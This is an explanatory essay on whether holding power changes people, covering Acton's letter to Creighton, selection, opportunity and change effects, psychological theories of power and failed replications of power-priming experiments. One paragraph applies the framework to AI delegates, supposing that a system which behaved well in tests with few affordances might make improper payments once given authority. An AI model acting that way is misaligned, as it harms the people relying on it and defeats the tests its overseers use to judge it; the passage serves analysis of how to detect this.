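# Whether holding power changes the person or AI system that holds it

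## What "power corrupts" claims, and three explanations that fit it

In its plain sense, "power corrupts" means that gaining power over others causes a person to behave worse than they would have without it. People apply the saying to managers, police officers and the treasurers of small clubs as readily as to kings and presidents. The claim matters because anyone choosing someone for a position of power, such as a voter or a company board, has to judge the candidates by their past behavior. If holding power changes people, a clean record is weak evidence of how they will act in office.

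Power here means control over outcomes that matter to other people, who have less control in return. Psychologists use similar definitions. Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) define power as a person's relative capacity to modify other people's states by providing or withholding resources or by punishing them. Because this capacity is relative, two business partners who can each ruin the other have great influence, but neither has power over the other in this sense. Power also differs from status. In *Social Hierarchy*, Magee and Galinsky tie power to the control of valued resources and status to respect. A celebrated violinist may have status without controlling anything that others need, while a judge whom the whole town despises still has the power to send people to prison.

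### Acton's letter to Creighton

The saying goes back to a letter that the British historian and politician Lord Acton wrote from Cannes on 5 April 1887 to Mandell Creighton, a Church of England clergyman and historian. First Things' *Power and corruption* recounts that Acton had written a critical review of Creighton's history of the papacy for a journal that Creighton edited. The review had not yet appeared, and in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* Acton asks for his manuscript back so he can correct some errors.

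Most of Acton's letter to Creighton deals with the Reformation and the Inquisition, and the two men disagree about how historians should judge dead rulers. Creighton had objected to historians who look down on people in authority from a "pinnacle of conscious rectitude". Acton took him to be asking historians to presume that popes and kings probably did no wrong. He replied that any presumption should run "against holders of power, increasing as the power increases". He reasoned that "historic responsibility has to make up for the want of legal responsibility", meaning that historians have to judge a medieval pope because no court could try him. After this argument he wrote the famous sentence, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

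The popular version drops "tends to", which changes the claim. A tendency allows exceptions, so one upright minister does not refute Acton. His second clause allows no exceptions, so a single good absolute ruler would be a problem for it. (WIST, an online collection of quotations, notes that people often paraphrase the line, and its own text, "All power tends to corrupt", adds an "All" that Acton's letter lacks.)

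A presumption is also weaker than a theory, since it only gives a judge a starting point when the evidence is thin. A historian could adopt Acton's presumption without believing that power changes anybody, because it would be sound if powerful men were criminals more often than other men for any reason. Someone choosing the next official has to care more about what the reason is.

Acton's own passage contains three different reasons why powerful people behave badly. He says great men are almost always bad "even when they exercise influence and not authority", which suggests that they were bad before they held office (though influence is arguably already a kind of power). He then adds "corruption by authority", the idea that office makes them worse. Finally, the "want of legal responsibility" meant that rulers could do things that would have sent other people to the gallows.

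Acton's examples do not show which of the three explanations is right. He writes that, if what one hears is true, Elizabeth I asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and William III ordered a minister to wipe out a Scottish clan. Acton does not describe what either monarch was like before taking the throne, and someone without power could not have given such orders, however wicked they were.

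Creighton replied four days later and conceded much. He agreed that the morality of men in power is "almost always lower than the morality of the mass of men". But he attributed this to their position, arguing that rulers act for an institution and that wrongdoing on its behalf troubles their conscience less than wrongdoing for themselves. He called the men in his history "men like myself, sorely tempted by the possession of power". On that account, they were no worse than other people to begin with, and the temptations and pressures of the post explain most of their lower morality.

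### Change, selection and opportunity

A disposition is what a person or AI system would do in a given situation, whether or not that situation ever arises. Most people are never offered a large bribe, but some of them would take one.

A change effect is the difference that holding power makes to what the same decider chooses when offered the same options. Taken literally, "power corrupts" means that power has such an effect. Magee and Galinsky give a modern version when they write that power "transforms individual psychology", so that the powerful think and act in ways that help them keep power and gain more. The definition leaves open how power might change the decider, which is a matter for psychological theory, and whether the change is for better or worse. Acton thought there was "no worse heresy than that the office sanctifies the holder of it", but the Roman historian Tacitus wrote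 in his *Histories* that Vespasian was the first emperor to change for the better.

A selection effect is a difference between power holders and other people that existed before the holders gained power. For example, ruthless people may want office more or be better at getting it. An opportunity effect is new conduct that power makes possible without changing the holder's dispositions. For example, an official may take bribes when a private citizen does not, only because nobody offers the citizen any. All three effects can occur together.

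An old rival to "power corrupts" is the view that power reveals character. Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* quotes Bias, one of the sages of early Greece, as saying that "rule will show the man". Aristotle's reason is that many people can behave well in their own affairs but not towards others, and a ruler has to deal with others all the time. Office therefore puts people in situations that show whether they can behave well towards others. In the terms above, this is an opportunity effect.

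The modern form of the saying is that to test a man's character, one should give him power. People usually credit it to Abraham Lincoln, but the words were about him, and Snopes' *Did Lincoln Say, 'If You Want to Test a Man's Character'* (2019) found that the mistake is nearly a century old. Damron's *Did Lincoln Say, 'To Test A Man's Character, Give Him Power'?* (2019) quotes the passage in which the orator Robert Ingersoll called power "the supreme test". Ingersoll was praising Lincoln, who he said had almost absolute power and used it only for mercy.

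The ancient Greek biographer Plutarch saw that a single life can support either saying. His *Sulla* (translation of 1916) describes a man who was cheerful from his youth and easily moved to tears, who used his early success moderately, and who then became a murderous dictator of Rome. Plutarch says Sulla's conduct gave great offices the reputation of making people "capricious, vain, and cruel". He asks whether power had reversed Sulla's nature or uncovered a baseness that was already there, and he leaves the answer to "some other treatise". He had no such doubt about Sulla's rival Marius, who he says was harsh from the start and became harsher with power.

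Tacitus's *Annals* contains two explanations of the emperor Tiberius's conduct. In the Internet Classics Archive translation, the senator Arruntius, about to kill himself, describes a change effect when he says that absolute power had "wholly perverted and changed" Tiberius despite his long experience of public affairs. Tacitus's own summary mostly describes an opportunity effect. He writes that Tiberius had an excellent reputation under his predecessor Augustus, kept up a pretence of virtue while certain relatives were alive, and "simply indulged his own inclinations" at the end, when fear and shame were gone.

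The best-known modern defender of "power reveals" is Robert Caro, the biographer of US president Lyndon Johnson. In the interview excerpted in History News Network's *Robert Caro*, he says that the longer he studies power, the less he believes it always corrupts, but that it always reveals. According to Truthdig's *Robert Caro, LBJ and the Pursuit of Power*, he thinks it can even "cleanse". Johnson's career fits this view. The young Johnson blackmailed a fellow student out of a school election and later stole a race for Congress, but he then steered the first civil rights legislation since the Civil War through the Senate.

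Caro's claim that power "always" reveals is hard to test, because if whatever a leader does in office counts as what he wanted all along, no conduct could show that power had changed him. Caro also studies one life at a time, and nobody can observe how Johnson would have behaved without power. *Interpersonal Power*, a research review by Sturm and Antonakis (2015), allows for both ideas: power can profoundly change its holder, and it also gives people the freedom to express themselves. That seems the sensible starting point, with the size of each effect to be settled by evidence.

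### A worked example

In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, 20 would accept a bribe if offered one. While all 100 are private citizens, nobody offers them bribes because they have no official favors to sell. The town then holds elections. The 20 want office more, or lie more readily to get it, so each has a 0.4 probability of winning a post, compared with 0.2 for each of the 80 honest people. On average, 8 of the 20 and 16 of the honest people win office, so 33% of officials take bribes.

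Suppose that taking office changes nobody in a town. A journalist could still find that eight of its 24 officials take bribes, that no private citizens do, and that none of the eight took bribes before taking office. Her findings would look like strong evidence that power corrupts people.

Now suppose the town fills its offices by lottery. On average, the officials resemble the town, so 20% of them take bribes, while none of the lottery's losers do. The lottery has removed the selection effect, which accounted for 13 of the 33 percentage points, but not the opportunity effect. Random assignment is the standard way to show that one thing causes another, and since only luck separates winners from losers, the difference between them does show that office causes bribe-taking. But office does this by bringing offers to people who were already willing to accept them.

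Finally, suppose that holding office does corrupt people, and a tenth of honest officials start taking bribes. The share of officials who take bribes then rises from 20% to 28% under the lottery, because a tenth of the honest 80% is another 8%, and from 33% to 40% under the election.

| How people get office | Office changes nobody | Office turns a tenth of the honest |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 20% | 28% |
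| Election that favours the crooked two to one | 33% | 40% |

An observer cannot tell which of these towns she is in just from the share of officials who take bribes. An election that changed nobody but favoured crooked candidates by a little over one and a half to one would also produce 28%.

To measure the change effect, she has to offer the lottery's losers the same bribe, with the same chance of getting caught. If 20% of the losers and 28% of the winners accept, the eight-point difference is due to change. She also needs the lottery, because comparing elected officials with other citizens would mix change with selection, even if both groups got identical offers.

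Outside a laboratory, it is hard to give people with and without power the same options, since power consists largely of having options that other people lack. An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving everyone a choice unrelated to the power they hold, such as whether to cheat at a game, but that choice may be a poor guide to what people do with real authority.

In the same town, all 100 adults have a clean record before the first election because none of them has ever been offered a bribe, so voters can't use records to predict who would take one. Suppose instead that ten of the 20 who would take bribes had handled money for an employer, stolen some of it and lost their jobs. If the town draws its officials by lot from the 90 people with clean records, 10 of whom are crooked, about 11% of officials will take bribes instead of 20%. So a clean record is informative to the extent that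 a person has already faced temptations like those of office.

If holding office changes nobody, a perfect record, one that exposed all 20, would bring the share of officials taking bribes to zero. If holding office corrupts a tenth of the honest, one official in ten would still take bribes. Better vetting can keep out people who were already crooked, but not those whom office corrupts, unless they differ from the rest in some way that a vetter could spot in advance.

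Real records are less reliable than the town's, because candidates know they are being watched. The Tribune's *The Lure and Exercise of Political Power* quotes Caro's remark that for a man still climbing "concealment is necessary", and that he needs less camouflage as he gains power. Acton sent Creighton a list of maxims for historians, in which he warned that "the best repute gives way under closer scrutiny".

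Observers can also misjudge someone who is hiding nothing. Before he became emperor, Galba governed the province of Africa with restraint and showed the same judgement in Spain. Tacitus says that everyone would have thought him fit to be emperor if he had never become one. Tacitus explains that people mistook Galba's complacency for wisdom because of his noble birth and the fears of the age, and does not say that the throne changed him. Galba had already held real power, but under emperors who could dismiss or kill him.

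### The same question about an AI system

These definitions also apply to AI systems, to which people have begun to hand decisions. An AI delegate is an AI system that someone has authorised to make decisions for them, such as approving refunds or running a company's purchasing. Its affordances are the actions that its tools, permissions and surroundings allow. For example, a model confined to a chat window can recommend a payment, but with access to the bank account it can make one. The stakes are what the people affected stand to gain or lose. A system that behaved well in tests with few affordances and nothing at stake is much like a candidate with a clean record. If it misbehaves once it has authority, the same three explanations are possible. The developer may have picked it over other versions because it scored well, for reasons that had little to do with how it would act in charge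 (selection). It may have been disposed to make improper payments all along but lacked the means (opportunity). Or being in charge may alter what it chooses even when the options are the same (change), though "change" needs careful use for a model whose weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. The comparison from the town would distinguish these explanations, and in one respect it is easier to run on software. An experimenter can start two identical copies of a model and give only one of them authority, which nobody could do with Sulla. It is still difficult to offer the other copy the same options.

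## Theories of how power acts on a person

In the hypothetical town, taking office turned a tenth of the honest officials into bribe-takers, but the example did not explain how. Psychologists have offered several explanations, mostly since the 1990s. Some point to the holder's motives or attention, and others to how people around the holder behave. They also disagree about whether power affects everyone the same way. Galinsky et al. (2003), in *From power to action*, assumed that most people experience power at some time and that it has "metamorphic effects" when they do. Other psychologists think power mostly brings out differences that were already there.

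### Approach and inhibition

Keltner and colleagues published the approach/inhibition theory in 2003. It dominated research on power for more than a decade, according to *How Power Affects People*, a 2017 review by the psychologist Ana Guinote. The theory uses two motivational systems from the work of the psychologist Jeffrey Gray. The behavioral approach system responds to rewards such as food and sex by moving a person towards them. The behavioral inhibition system responds to threats and likely punishments by making the person stop what they are doing, become watchful and feel bad.

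Power brings its holder more rewards and leaves fewer people able to interfere. The rewards keep the approach system active, which puts the holder in a better mood and makes them notice chances of gain more readily than dangers, think more quickly and automatically, and act on impulses that someone else would hold back. People with little power meet more threats and penalties, which keep the inhibition system active, so they think more carefully, especially about what others want. If a junior employee and her boss both think of a cutting joke during a meeting, for example, she pauses to consider how he would take it, while he tells his without pausing.

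If the boss tells the joke only because nobody there can punish him, that is an opportunity effect. But according to the theory, power makes him less restrained in general, even in places where his rank gives him no protection, such as an airport queue, and that would be a change effect.

The theory predicts that powerful people rely more on stereotypes and rules of thumb. Keltner and colleagues cite a study of US Supreme Court opinions in which justices writing for a minority reasoned in a more complex way than those writing for a unanimous court, though this may be because dissenters have an opposing opinion to answer. The theory also predicts that powerful people are worse at reading other people's attitudes, more inclined to use people for their own ends, and more likely to take risks because they are thinking about what they might win.

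Keltner and colleagues also expect powerful people to act more in line with their own traits, so the theory does not predict that power makes everyone behave badly. Less restraint might make a warm person warmer. They add that accountability and threats to the holder's position limit the effects of power.

Later researchers have challenged several links in this chain, including the one between power and mood. Leach's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Ups and Downs*, combined five studies with 1,046 participants and found that power lifted people's mood in neutral and pleasant situations but made no difference in unpleasant ones.

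Guinote agrees that power makes people pursue things more eagerly, but disputes the emphasis on rewards. She thinks powerful people mostly pursue aims such as growing a business, and only sometimes pleasure. She describes a study of monkeys in which the dominant animals had raised levels of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation, yet the subordinate animals took more cocaine when they had the chance. If high rank made animals seek rewards, the dominant ones should have taken more.

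In *Power leads to action because it releases the psychological brakes on action*, Pike and Galinsky (2020) disagree with the theory about the mechanism, arguing that power leads people to act by weakening their inhibitions. In their account, powerful people think failure is less likely and would hurt less. They also see other people's views less clearly, so they expect fewer social consequences from acting. This account also predicts more risk-taking, but because risks seem safer rather than because rewards seem larger. Pike and Galinsky call for more research on whether power is linked to approach.

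Most people with power also have someone above them. A shift supervisor may defer to a manager at nine and scold a cleaner at ten, and it is not obvious which system should then dominate. *The Psychological Experience of Middle-Power in Social Hierarchies* (Anicich, 2016) extends the theory to people who often switch between dealing with superiors and subordinates.

### Social distance

An older model, proposed by the psychologist Susan Fiske in 1993, is based on attention. Nobody can attend closely to everyone, so people watch those who control what happens to them. Subordinates control little that a powerful person wants, so the powerful person can get by with a stereotype of them. *Power as Active Self* (Guinote and Chen, 2018) describes an experiment in which monkeys also attended to the powerful: male rhesus monkeys gave up a drink they liked in order to see the faces of high-ranking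 monkeys.

In *The social distance theory of power*, Magee and Smith also begin with unequal dependence, but they propose that the person who needs the other less feels more distant. A landlord with 40 flats can do without any particular tenant, while each tenant relies on her to mend the boiler. The tenants learn her moods and know when to ask for a repair, but she may not remember their names.

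Distance then affects the power holder in two ways. She compares herself less with the people below her, is harder for them to influence, and thinks less about what is going on in their minds. She also thinks more abstractly, as people tend to do about distant things, so a landlord thinks of "arrears" rather than a tenant's lost job. People who think abstractly pay more attention to the gist than to the details, and more to whether a goal is worthwhile than to whether it is achievable. That could lead her to make risky decisions even if she doesn't like danger. A landlord picturing the renovated building may give little thought to whether the builder will finish it.

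The theory's clearest prediction is lower empathy, but this does not always lead to worse conduct. A judge who felt close to some defendants might be too lenient with them, and distance could help her treat everyone alike. The theory also explains neglect better than theft, because distance from her tenants can lead a landlord to forget to fix their boiler, but stealing their deposits also requires wanting the money.

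Researchers also often assumed that power creates distance with little direct evidence, as Lammers, Galinsky and colleagues noted in *Power Increases Social Distance* (2012). They ran five experiments and concluded that power does increase distance. The claim that distance leads to poor understanding of others is less secure. Guinote finds mixed evidence on whether powerful people judge others less accurately. They are often more accurate than powerless people about the traits that matter for the task at hand, which is hard to explain if power simply makes other people seem far away.

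### Focus on a goal

Guinote argues that power narrows attention to whichever goal is foremost in the holder's mind. Most people divide their attention between their own aims, other people's wishes and possible trouble. People with power can ignore much of this, so they focus on a single goal, decide faster and persist longer. They pay close attention to subordinates who matter to the goal and may barely notice the others.

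The effect of power on a person therefore depends on where their goal comes from. According to Guinote, it can come from their role, the task at hand, lasting inclinations or opportunities in the situation. When researchers asked managers in 15 countries to list important goals, growth of the business came first. If that is a manager's main goal, power would make them decisive about sales and inattentive to tired staff.

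Guinote and Chen describe the same idea in terms of the "active self", the part of a person's self-knowledge in use at a given moment, which they think power magnifies. For example, a charitable woman who takes over a cut-throat sales team has her own charitable goals but also encounters the team's competitive ones. On Guinote and Chen's account, whichever tendency is most active at the time will guide what she does, and power will strengthen its influence.

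Guinote expects power to make people's behavior vary more from one situation to another, whereas Keltner and colleagues expect it to make behavior more consistent. In Guinote's theory, the same person could be generous while chairing a charity and grasping while negotiating a bonus. Guinote predicts that powerful people will show more empathy when their job is about people. Their judgment should be sharp on whatever serves their goal but careless elsewhere, and they may take risks because they overlook obstacles. In one experiment Guinote describes, students who believed they were making decisions for other students were more likely to underestimate how long their own coursework would take.

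Power is still not neutral. Guinote points out that self-serving impulses are common and automatic, so most people have some that power can magnify. She thinks power intensifies these impulses when they are active and nobody is supervising the holder. But a holder whose own values or organization's culture favor other people may behave better with power than without it.

The theory's flexibility is also a weakness, because one can explain almost any conduct afterwards by naming a goal that must have been active. Caro's claim that power always reveals has the same problem. A fair test has to set or measure the goal beforehand. In one of Guinote's experiments, participants described either a working day or a day of leisure before they read information about both. The powerful participants shifted their attention more than the others did to match the kind of day they had described.

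### Flattery, filtered news and weak consequences

Much of the cause may also lie in the people around the holder. Subordinates who depend on a boss have reasons to praise her and to keep bad news from her, so she comes to see her own conduct as better than it is. Fewer people can punish her mistakes, so she seldom learns about them that way either. She may treat her staff badly while believing that they are happy. Guinote and Chen cite research in which powerful people overestimated how much others liked and agreed with them.

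*A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power* (Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues, 2008) describes what normally restrains people who hold power. Groups give power to people who advance the group's interests, and restrain them through reputation and gossip. Subordinates can form alliances against a bad leader, and power holders restrain themselves by keeping a modest view of their own power. If this is right, people should be more likely to misuse power where gossip never reaches them, where subordinates are afraid to form alliances, or where flattery inflates their view of their own power.

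The most direct evidence in Guinote's review that feedback matters is an experiment by Oc and colleagues, in which participants repeatedly divided resources between themselves and others. Power made people favor themselves more. Powerful participants became fairer when recipients gave candid feedback and more selfish when the feedback was compliant. But a few rounds of a game are very different from twenty years of deference from courtiers.

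Weak consequences are an opportunity effect, because a bribe is a better offer to someone who is unlikely to get caught. Flattery can alter what a holder chooses even when the options are the same, so it counts as a change effect. But flattery works through false information, so better information should undo at least part of it. A frank adviser or an outside audit might therefore do more good than replacing the holder, since a successor would soon hear the same praise.

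### Power as responsibility

Power may also make people more considerate. Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, distinguishes structural power, which comes with a role, from the sense of power, the feeling of having it. She argues that a sense of power is likely to make people in powerful roles feel responsible, and so respond more to other people's views and needs. A new head nurse who realizes that her rota determines who spends Christmas with their children may consult the staff more than she did as their colleague.

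Tost describes a second path, in which becoming conscious of one's power activates an unconscious association between power and assertive, self-directed action. The head nurse could feel more responsible for her staff and also become more willing to overrule them.

Tost suspects that psychologists have missed the link between power and responsibility because of their methods. A common one is power priming, which makes people feel powerful by having them recall, imagine or read about power, without giving them any. A participant remembering a time in charge has nobody depending on her at that moment. Tost also agrees with the psychologist Jennifer Overbeck's complaint that psychologists tend to describe powerful people as if they had no constraints or obligations.

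Guinote accepts that power often makes people feel responsible, but she thinks this depends on the person and the culture. She reports that collectivist cultures associate power with responsibility, while individualist cultures see it more as a chance to pursue one's own interests. She also cites research on caregivers, including teachers, in which those who felt powerless punished more and were less effective. If so, some abuse comes from people who have power over others but feel powerless.

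A power holder who feels responsible can still behave badly, depending on whom they feel responsible to. Like the rulers Creighton described, a minister who feels responsible to her party might lie to the public on its behalf.

### Whether everyone changes

Approach/inhibition theory and social distance theory predict that power changes nearly everyone in the same direction, though Keltner and colleagues allow that individual traits have some influence. Guinote's theory mainly predicts that power amplifies differences between people and between situations.

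| Theory | Judgment | Empathy | Risk-taking | Who changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach/inhibition | Quicker, with more stereotypes | Lower | Higher, because gains stand out | Nearly everyone, partly in line with their traits |
| Social distance | More abstract, harder to influence | Lower | Higher if the holder overlooks difficulties | Anyone whom others need more than the holder needs them |
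| Goal focus | Sharp on the goal, careless elsewhere | Depends on whether the goal involves people | Depends on the goal | People diverge according to their goals |
| Flattery and feedback | Worse, because the news is filtered | Lower, through ignorance | Higher, because warnings do not arrive | Anyone with compliant subordinates |
| Responsibility | Takes more account of others' views | Higher | No clear prediction | People who feel responsible |

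Suppose that ten people each divide $10 with a stranger, and that without power five of them give $4 and five give $6. If power makes everyone more selfish, and each person gives $1 less, the average falls from $5 to $4. If power instead amplifies the differences between people, the first five might give $2 and the others $8. Everyone's choice has changed, but the average is still $5, so an experimenter who compared only the averages would conclude that power has no effect. To see the pattern, she would need to know beforehand who was generous.

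If power makes everyone meaner by the same amount, the candidate for office who gave $6 before is still the better choice but will now give only $5. If power amplifies differences, that candidate will give $8 and the other $2, so checking candidates' characters matters even more than it would if power changed nobody. This fits Guinote's advice to select ethical candidates, though on her theory a candidate's record cannot show which goals the new role will supply. If flattery is the main problem, a good record offers little protection, and voters or boards should pay more attention to who will be able to tell the official the truth.

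Guinote notes that people who rise to power tend to be energetic, assertive and decisive before they get it, and she thinks power produces these same qualities. Psychologists have therefore given power, or the feeling of it, to people who did not seek it.

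## Experiments that make people feel powerful

Priming has an advantage over studying officials. Remembering being in charge of a summer camp does not let a student do anything she could not do before, so opportunity cannot explain her later behavior. Students are randomly assigned to remember having power, so selection cannot explain it either. If the groups then behave differently, either the priming changed the students or the experiment is flawed. At best, though, these experiments measure the effects of feeling powerful, not of holding power.

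### The recall task

Many of these experiments use a writing task that Galinsky et al. introduced in 2003. They asked one group of students to recall "a particular incident in which you had power over another individual or individuals". They defined power as controlling whether other people could get something they wanted, or being in a position to evaluate them. The students had 19 lines to describe what happened and how they felt. Another group wrote about an incident in which someone else had power over them.

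If people who remember having power behave differently from people who remember being powerless, the first memory may have made one group bolder, or the second may have made the other more timid. Researchers therefore often add a neutral group, whose members describe an ordinary event such as a conversation from the day before. In *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?*, Leach, Weick and Lammers had their neutral group write about their last trip to buy groceries, noting that no properly validated neutral task existed for their purpose. Even that memory may bring some feeling of control, since shoppers choose what to buy.

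### The well-known findings

The first experiment by Galinsky et al. used assigned roles instead of memories. Thirty-two students and university staff came to the laboratory in groups of two or three. The experimenter told one person in each group that they had been chosen as the best manager for a Lego-building task based on a leadership questionnaire, but the choice was random. The manager would direct the others, evaluate them in private and decide how to split a $15 bonus. Before building, everyone played one hand of simulated blackjack, holding 16 against a dealer's 10.

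Twelve of the 13 managers took another card, compared with 11 of the 19 subordinates (58%). Of 17 other people who were given no role, 59% took one, which suggests that being a manager made people bolder and being a subordinate did not inhibit them. Taking a card is the better bet in that position, though more than two-thirds of professional players decline it, so if power changed the managers' choices, it improved them.

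The managers may have thought that their role called for decisiveness, or they may have been too busy planning the Lego task to think about cards. Galinsky et al. designed the recall task to avoid both problems. In their next experiment, 66 students wrote about a memory of having power or lacking it. Each student then went to a separate room where a fan was blowing straight at the chair, and nothing indicated whether they could touch it. There, to reinforce the memory, students who had recalled power first divided lottery tickets between themselves and another student, while the others guessed how someone else would divide them. The researchers analyzed data from 59 students. Of the 26 who had recalled power, 18 (69%) moved the fan or turned it off, compared with 14 of the other 33 (42%). The experiment had no neutral group.

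In a third experiment, people who had recalled having power were more likely to act in a game about a shared fund, whether acting meant taking from the fund or giving to it. This is evidence that power makes people bolder, but it doesn't support the idea that power makes them selfish.

The blackjack and fan results also depend on very few people. Psychologists usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Under the standard test, the blackjack difference would no longer have been significant if a second manager had declined a card, and the fan difference would no longer have been significant if one more student had put up with the fan after recalling power.

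In 2006, Galinsky and three colleagues tested whether power affects perspective-taking. After the recall task, they asked people to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. Some drew it so that a person facing them could read it, and others drew it as if reading it from the inside, so that it looked backwards to everyone else. People who had recalled having power were nearly three times as likely to draw the backwards E as people who had recalled lacking it. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people less inclined to adopt someone else's point of view. The result is weak evidence about compassion, however, because a person can draw the E backwards and still care a great deal about others.

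*Power, optimism, and risk-taking* (Anderson and Galinsky, 2006) reported five studies. People who had recalled having power, or who generally felt powerful, saw risks more optimistically. In one study, those who had recalled having power said they were more willing to risk unprotected sex. In another, people who felt more powerful during a negotiation revealed more about what they wanted, but the researchers had not assigned that feeling, so people who were already bold might simply have felt powerful. Anderson and Galinsky attributed the effect to optimism about the risks rather than to people's confidence in their own abilities. This fits Pike and Galinsky's later view that power makes dangers look smaller.

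Fast and colleagues (2009) studied illusory control, the belief that one can influence an outcome that depends on chance. They offered people a prize for predicting the roll of a die and let them choose who would roll it. Everyone who had recalled having power chose to roll it themselves, compared with fewer than 70% of the others. Rolling the die yourself doesn't improve your odds, but it has no downside, so some volunteers may have chosen to roll because they enjoyed it.

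*Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010) reports the finding closest to "power corrupts". In its first experiment, participants who felt powerful condemned other people's cheating more strongly than the powerless did, and cheated more themselves. According to the Los Angeles Times (2010), participants could cheat furtively in a dice game. Nobody else sees the individual rolls in such a game, so researchers can detect cheating only from a group's average score. In other experiments, participants judged acts such as padding an expense claim or keeping a bicycle one had found. Half judged these acts in other people, and half in themselves. The powerful were stricter about others and more lenient about themselves.

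Investigators in the Netherlands later found that Diederik Stapel, the paper's second author, had fabricated data in dozens of papers. Their finding does not implicate his co-authors, Lammers and Galinsky, or show that the hypocrisy data are false. But the result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

### Repeating the experiments

Psychologists often express the size of an effect as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. In 2012, Burgmer and Englich reported that people who had recalled having power were better at golf putting, with a *d* of 0.71. With an effect that large, a random member of the power group would outscore a random member of the other group about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

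Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, tried to repeat the result. Their 73 students wrote for three minutes and then took eight putts for candy. The power group sank 4.25 putts on average and the control group 4.05. They wondered whether the task had been too easy, so they doubled the distance for another 70 students. The power group again did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also ran online experiments in which people traced a drawing while seeing their movements inverted. Across 603 people, the effect on motor skill was *d* = 0.09, which means a random member of the power group would outperform a random member of the control group about 53% of the time. The data were consistent with anything from a tiny harm to a small benefit (95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.22).

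The gap between 0.71 and 0.09 in the golf results illustrates a problem with many of the older experiments. A study with 20 people in each group reaches statistical significance only if the measured effect (*d*) is about 0.64 or higher. If the true effect is 0.09, that happens only when chance inflates it about sevenfold or more. Journals prefer to publish significant results, so readers mostly see the studies with inflated effects. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 would require about 1,900 people in each group.

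*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) was a far larger test of the link between power and perspective-taking, which it repeated along with nine other known effects. It covered 2,696 people from 20 university participant pools and another 737 online. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists this as a failed replication and quotes the researchers' conclusion that they found no evidence of an effect.

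The forehead experiment itself has not replicated well either. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated it in person and then in online samples from the United States and Britain. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. Across all the samples, the odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 means power makes no difference, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33. That range is consistent with a small effect, but not with a threefold difference like the original one.

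If Pike and Galinsky are right that powerful people expect fewer social consequences, feeling powerful should make people care less about their reputations. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, by Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell, reports three studies that tested this. All three were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. They planned for about 300 students in the first, enough to detect an effect about half the size of the original golf result. In the first two studies, neither recalling power nor a task using words about power reliably made people feel more powerful, and neither changed their concern for reputation. The third study is more informative because its modified recall task did make people feel more powerful, so it could test the hypothesis. The task still had no detectable effect on how much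 people cared about their reputations.

### Power posing

Power posing is meant to make people feel powerful by changing their posture. In 2010, Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported that people who held open, expansive postures for two minutes gambled more readily than people who held closed ones, and that their hormone levels changed too. The idea became famous well beyond psychology.

Ranehill and colleagues (2015) then found no effect of the poses on hormones or risk tolerance in a larger sample of men and women. Garrison and colleagues preregistered another test, which they described for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They copied the two-minute poses and also told people to look either straight ahead or down at the floor, expecting a dominant gaze to strengthen the effect. They measured risk-taking by offering a small gamble. The statistician Andrew Gelman reported on his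 blog, Statistical Modeling (2016), that they found no evidence that the poses had any effect. Carney wrote in the same year that she no longer believed the effect was real.

Gelman thought that Garrison and colleagues should have explained how the 2010 paper got its significant results. His own explanation is that its researchers had many choices in analyzing the data, such as which outcomes to report and which participants to leave out. Each choice may look reasonable, but someone who makes them after seeing the data can find a significant difference in noise without intending to deceive. Preregistration removes most of those choices.

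### Does the record of other priming studies apply?

Power priming is a form of social priming, in which a cue such as a list of words about old age supposedly alters people's behavior. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of 49 findings. The mean effect size (*d*) was 0.72 in the original studies, which averaged 63 participants, and 0.14 in the replications, which averaged 434.

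When the team included an author of the original study, 12 of 18 repetitions succeeded. None of the 52 repetitions by independent teams succeeded, and their average effect was almost exactly zero (*d* = 0.002).

It would be a mistake to apply that zero to the recall task, because Mac Giolla and colleagues define social priming in terms of subtle, incidental cues, while people doing the recall task spend several minutes deliberately writing about having power. Their figures also average over many kinds of cue, with no separate estimate for power. Their results are most relevant to the study in which Anderson and Galinsky primed power without people's awareness. For the recall task, they are mainly a reason to distrust small studies that nobody outside the original team has repeated.

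A large meta-analysis by Dai and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion, that social priming is real and that the effect remains after correcting for bias. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that such corrections are imperfect, so a meta-analysis of a biased literature is likely to be biased too. Preregistered replications avoid most of that problem, so their evidence is more persuasive here.

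### Feeling powerful, or guessing what the researcher wants

Researchers usually check that a prime has worked by asking people how powerful they were, but the question is often about the remembered event. Cusack and colleagues, for example, asked how much people had felt in charge of the situation they described. A person may answer "completely" about a summer job ten years ago without feeling any more powerful during the experiment.

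Even that easy check can fail. In the first golf experiment by Cusack and colleagues, independent raters scored the narrators' power at 5.4 out of 8 in the power group's essays and 1.3 in the control group's. But the writers themselves barely differed in how much in charge they remembered feeling (3.5 against 3.3 out of 5).

Leach and colleagues combined several recall studies and found that people who wrote about controlling others remembered having more influence than people who wrote about lacking such control. But they did not remember having more freedom from other people's control, and reported about as much of it as the grocery shoppers did. Galinsky et al. defined power as control over resources "without social interference", and several theories attribute the effects of power to that freedom. The recall task may therefore leave out the part of power that matters most in these theories.

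Another problem is expectancy effects, in which participants work out what a researcher hopes to see and behave that way, perhaps without noticing. Someone who has just written about being in charge, and who then gets a chance to be bold, can easily guess what the researcher expects. Most people already believe that the powerful act decisively and do as they please, so participants who acted out that belief would produce the predicted result. The experimenter can also influence participants with a tone of voice or an encouraging look.

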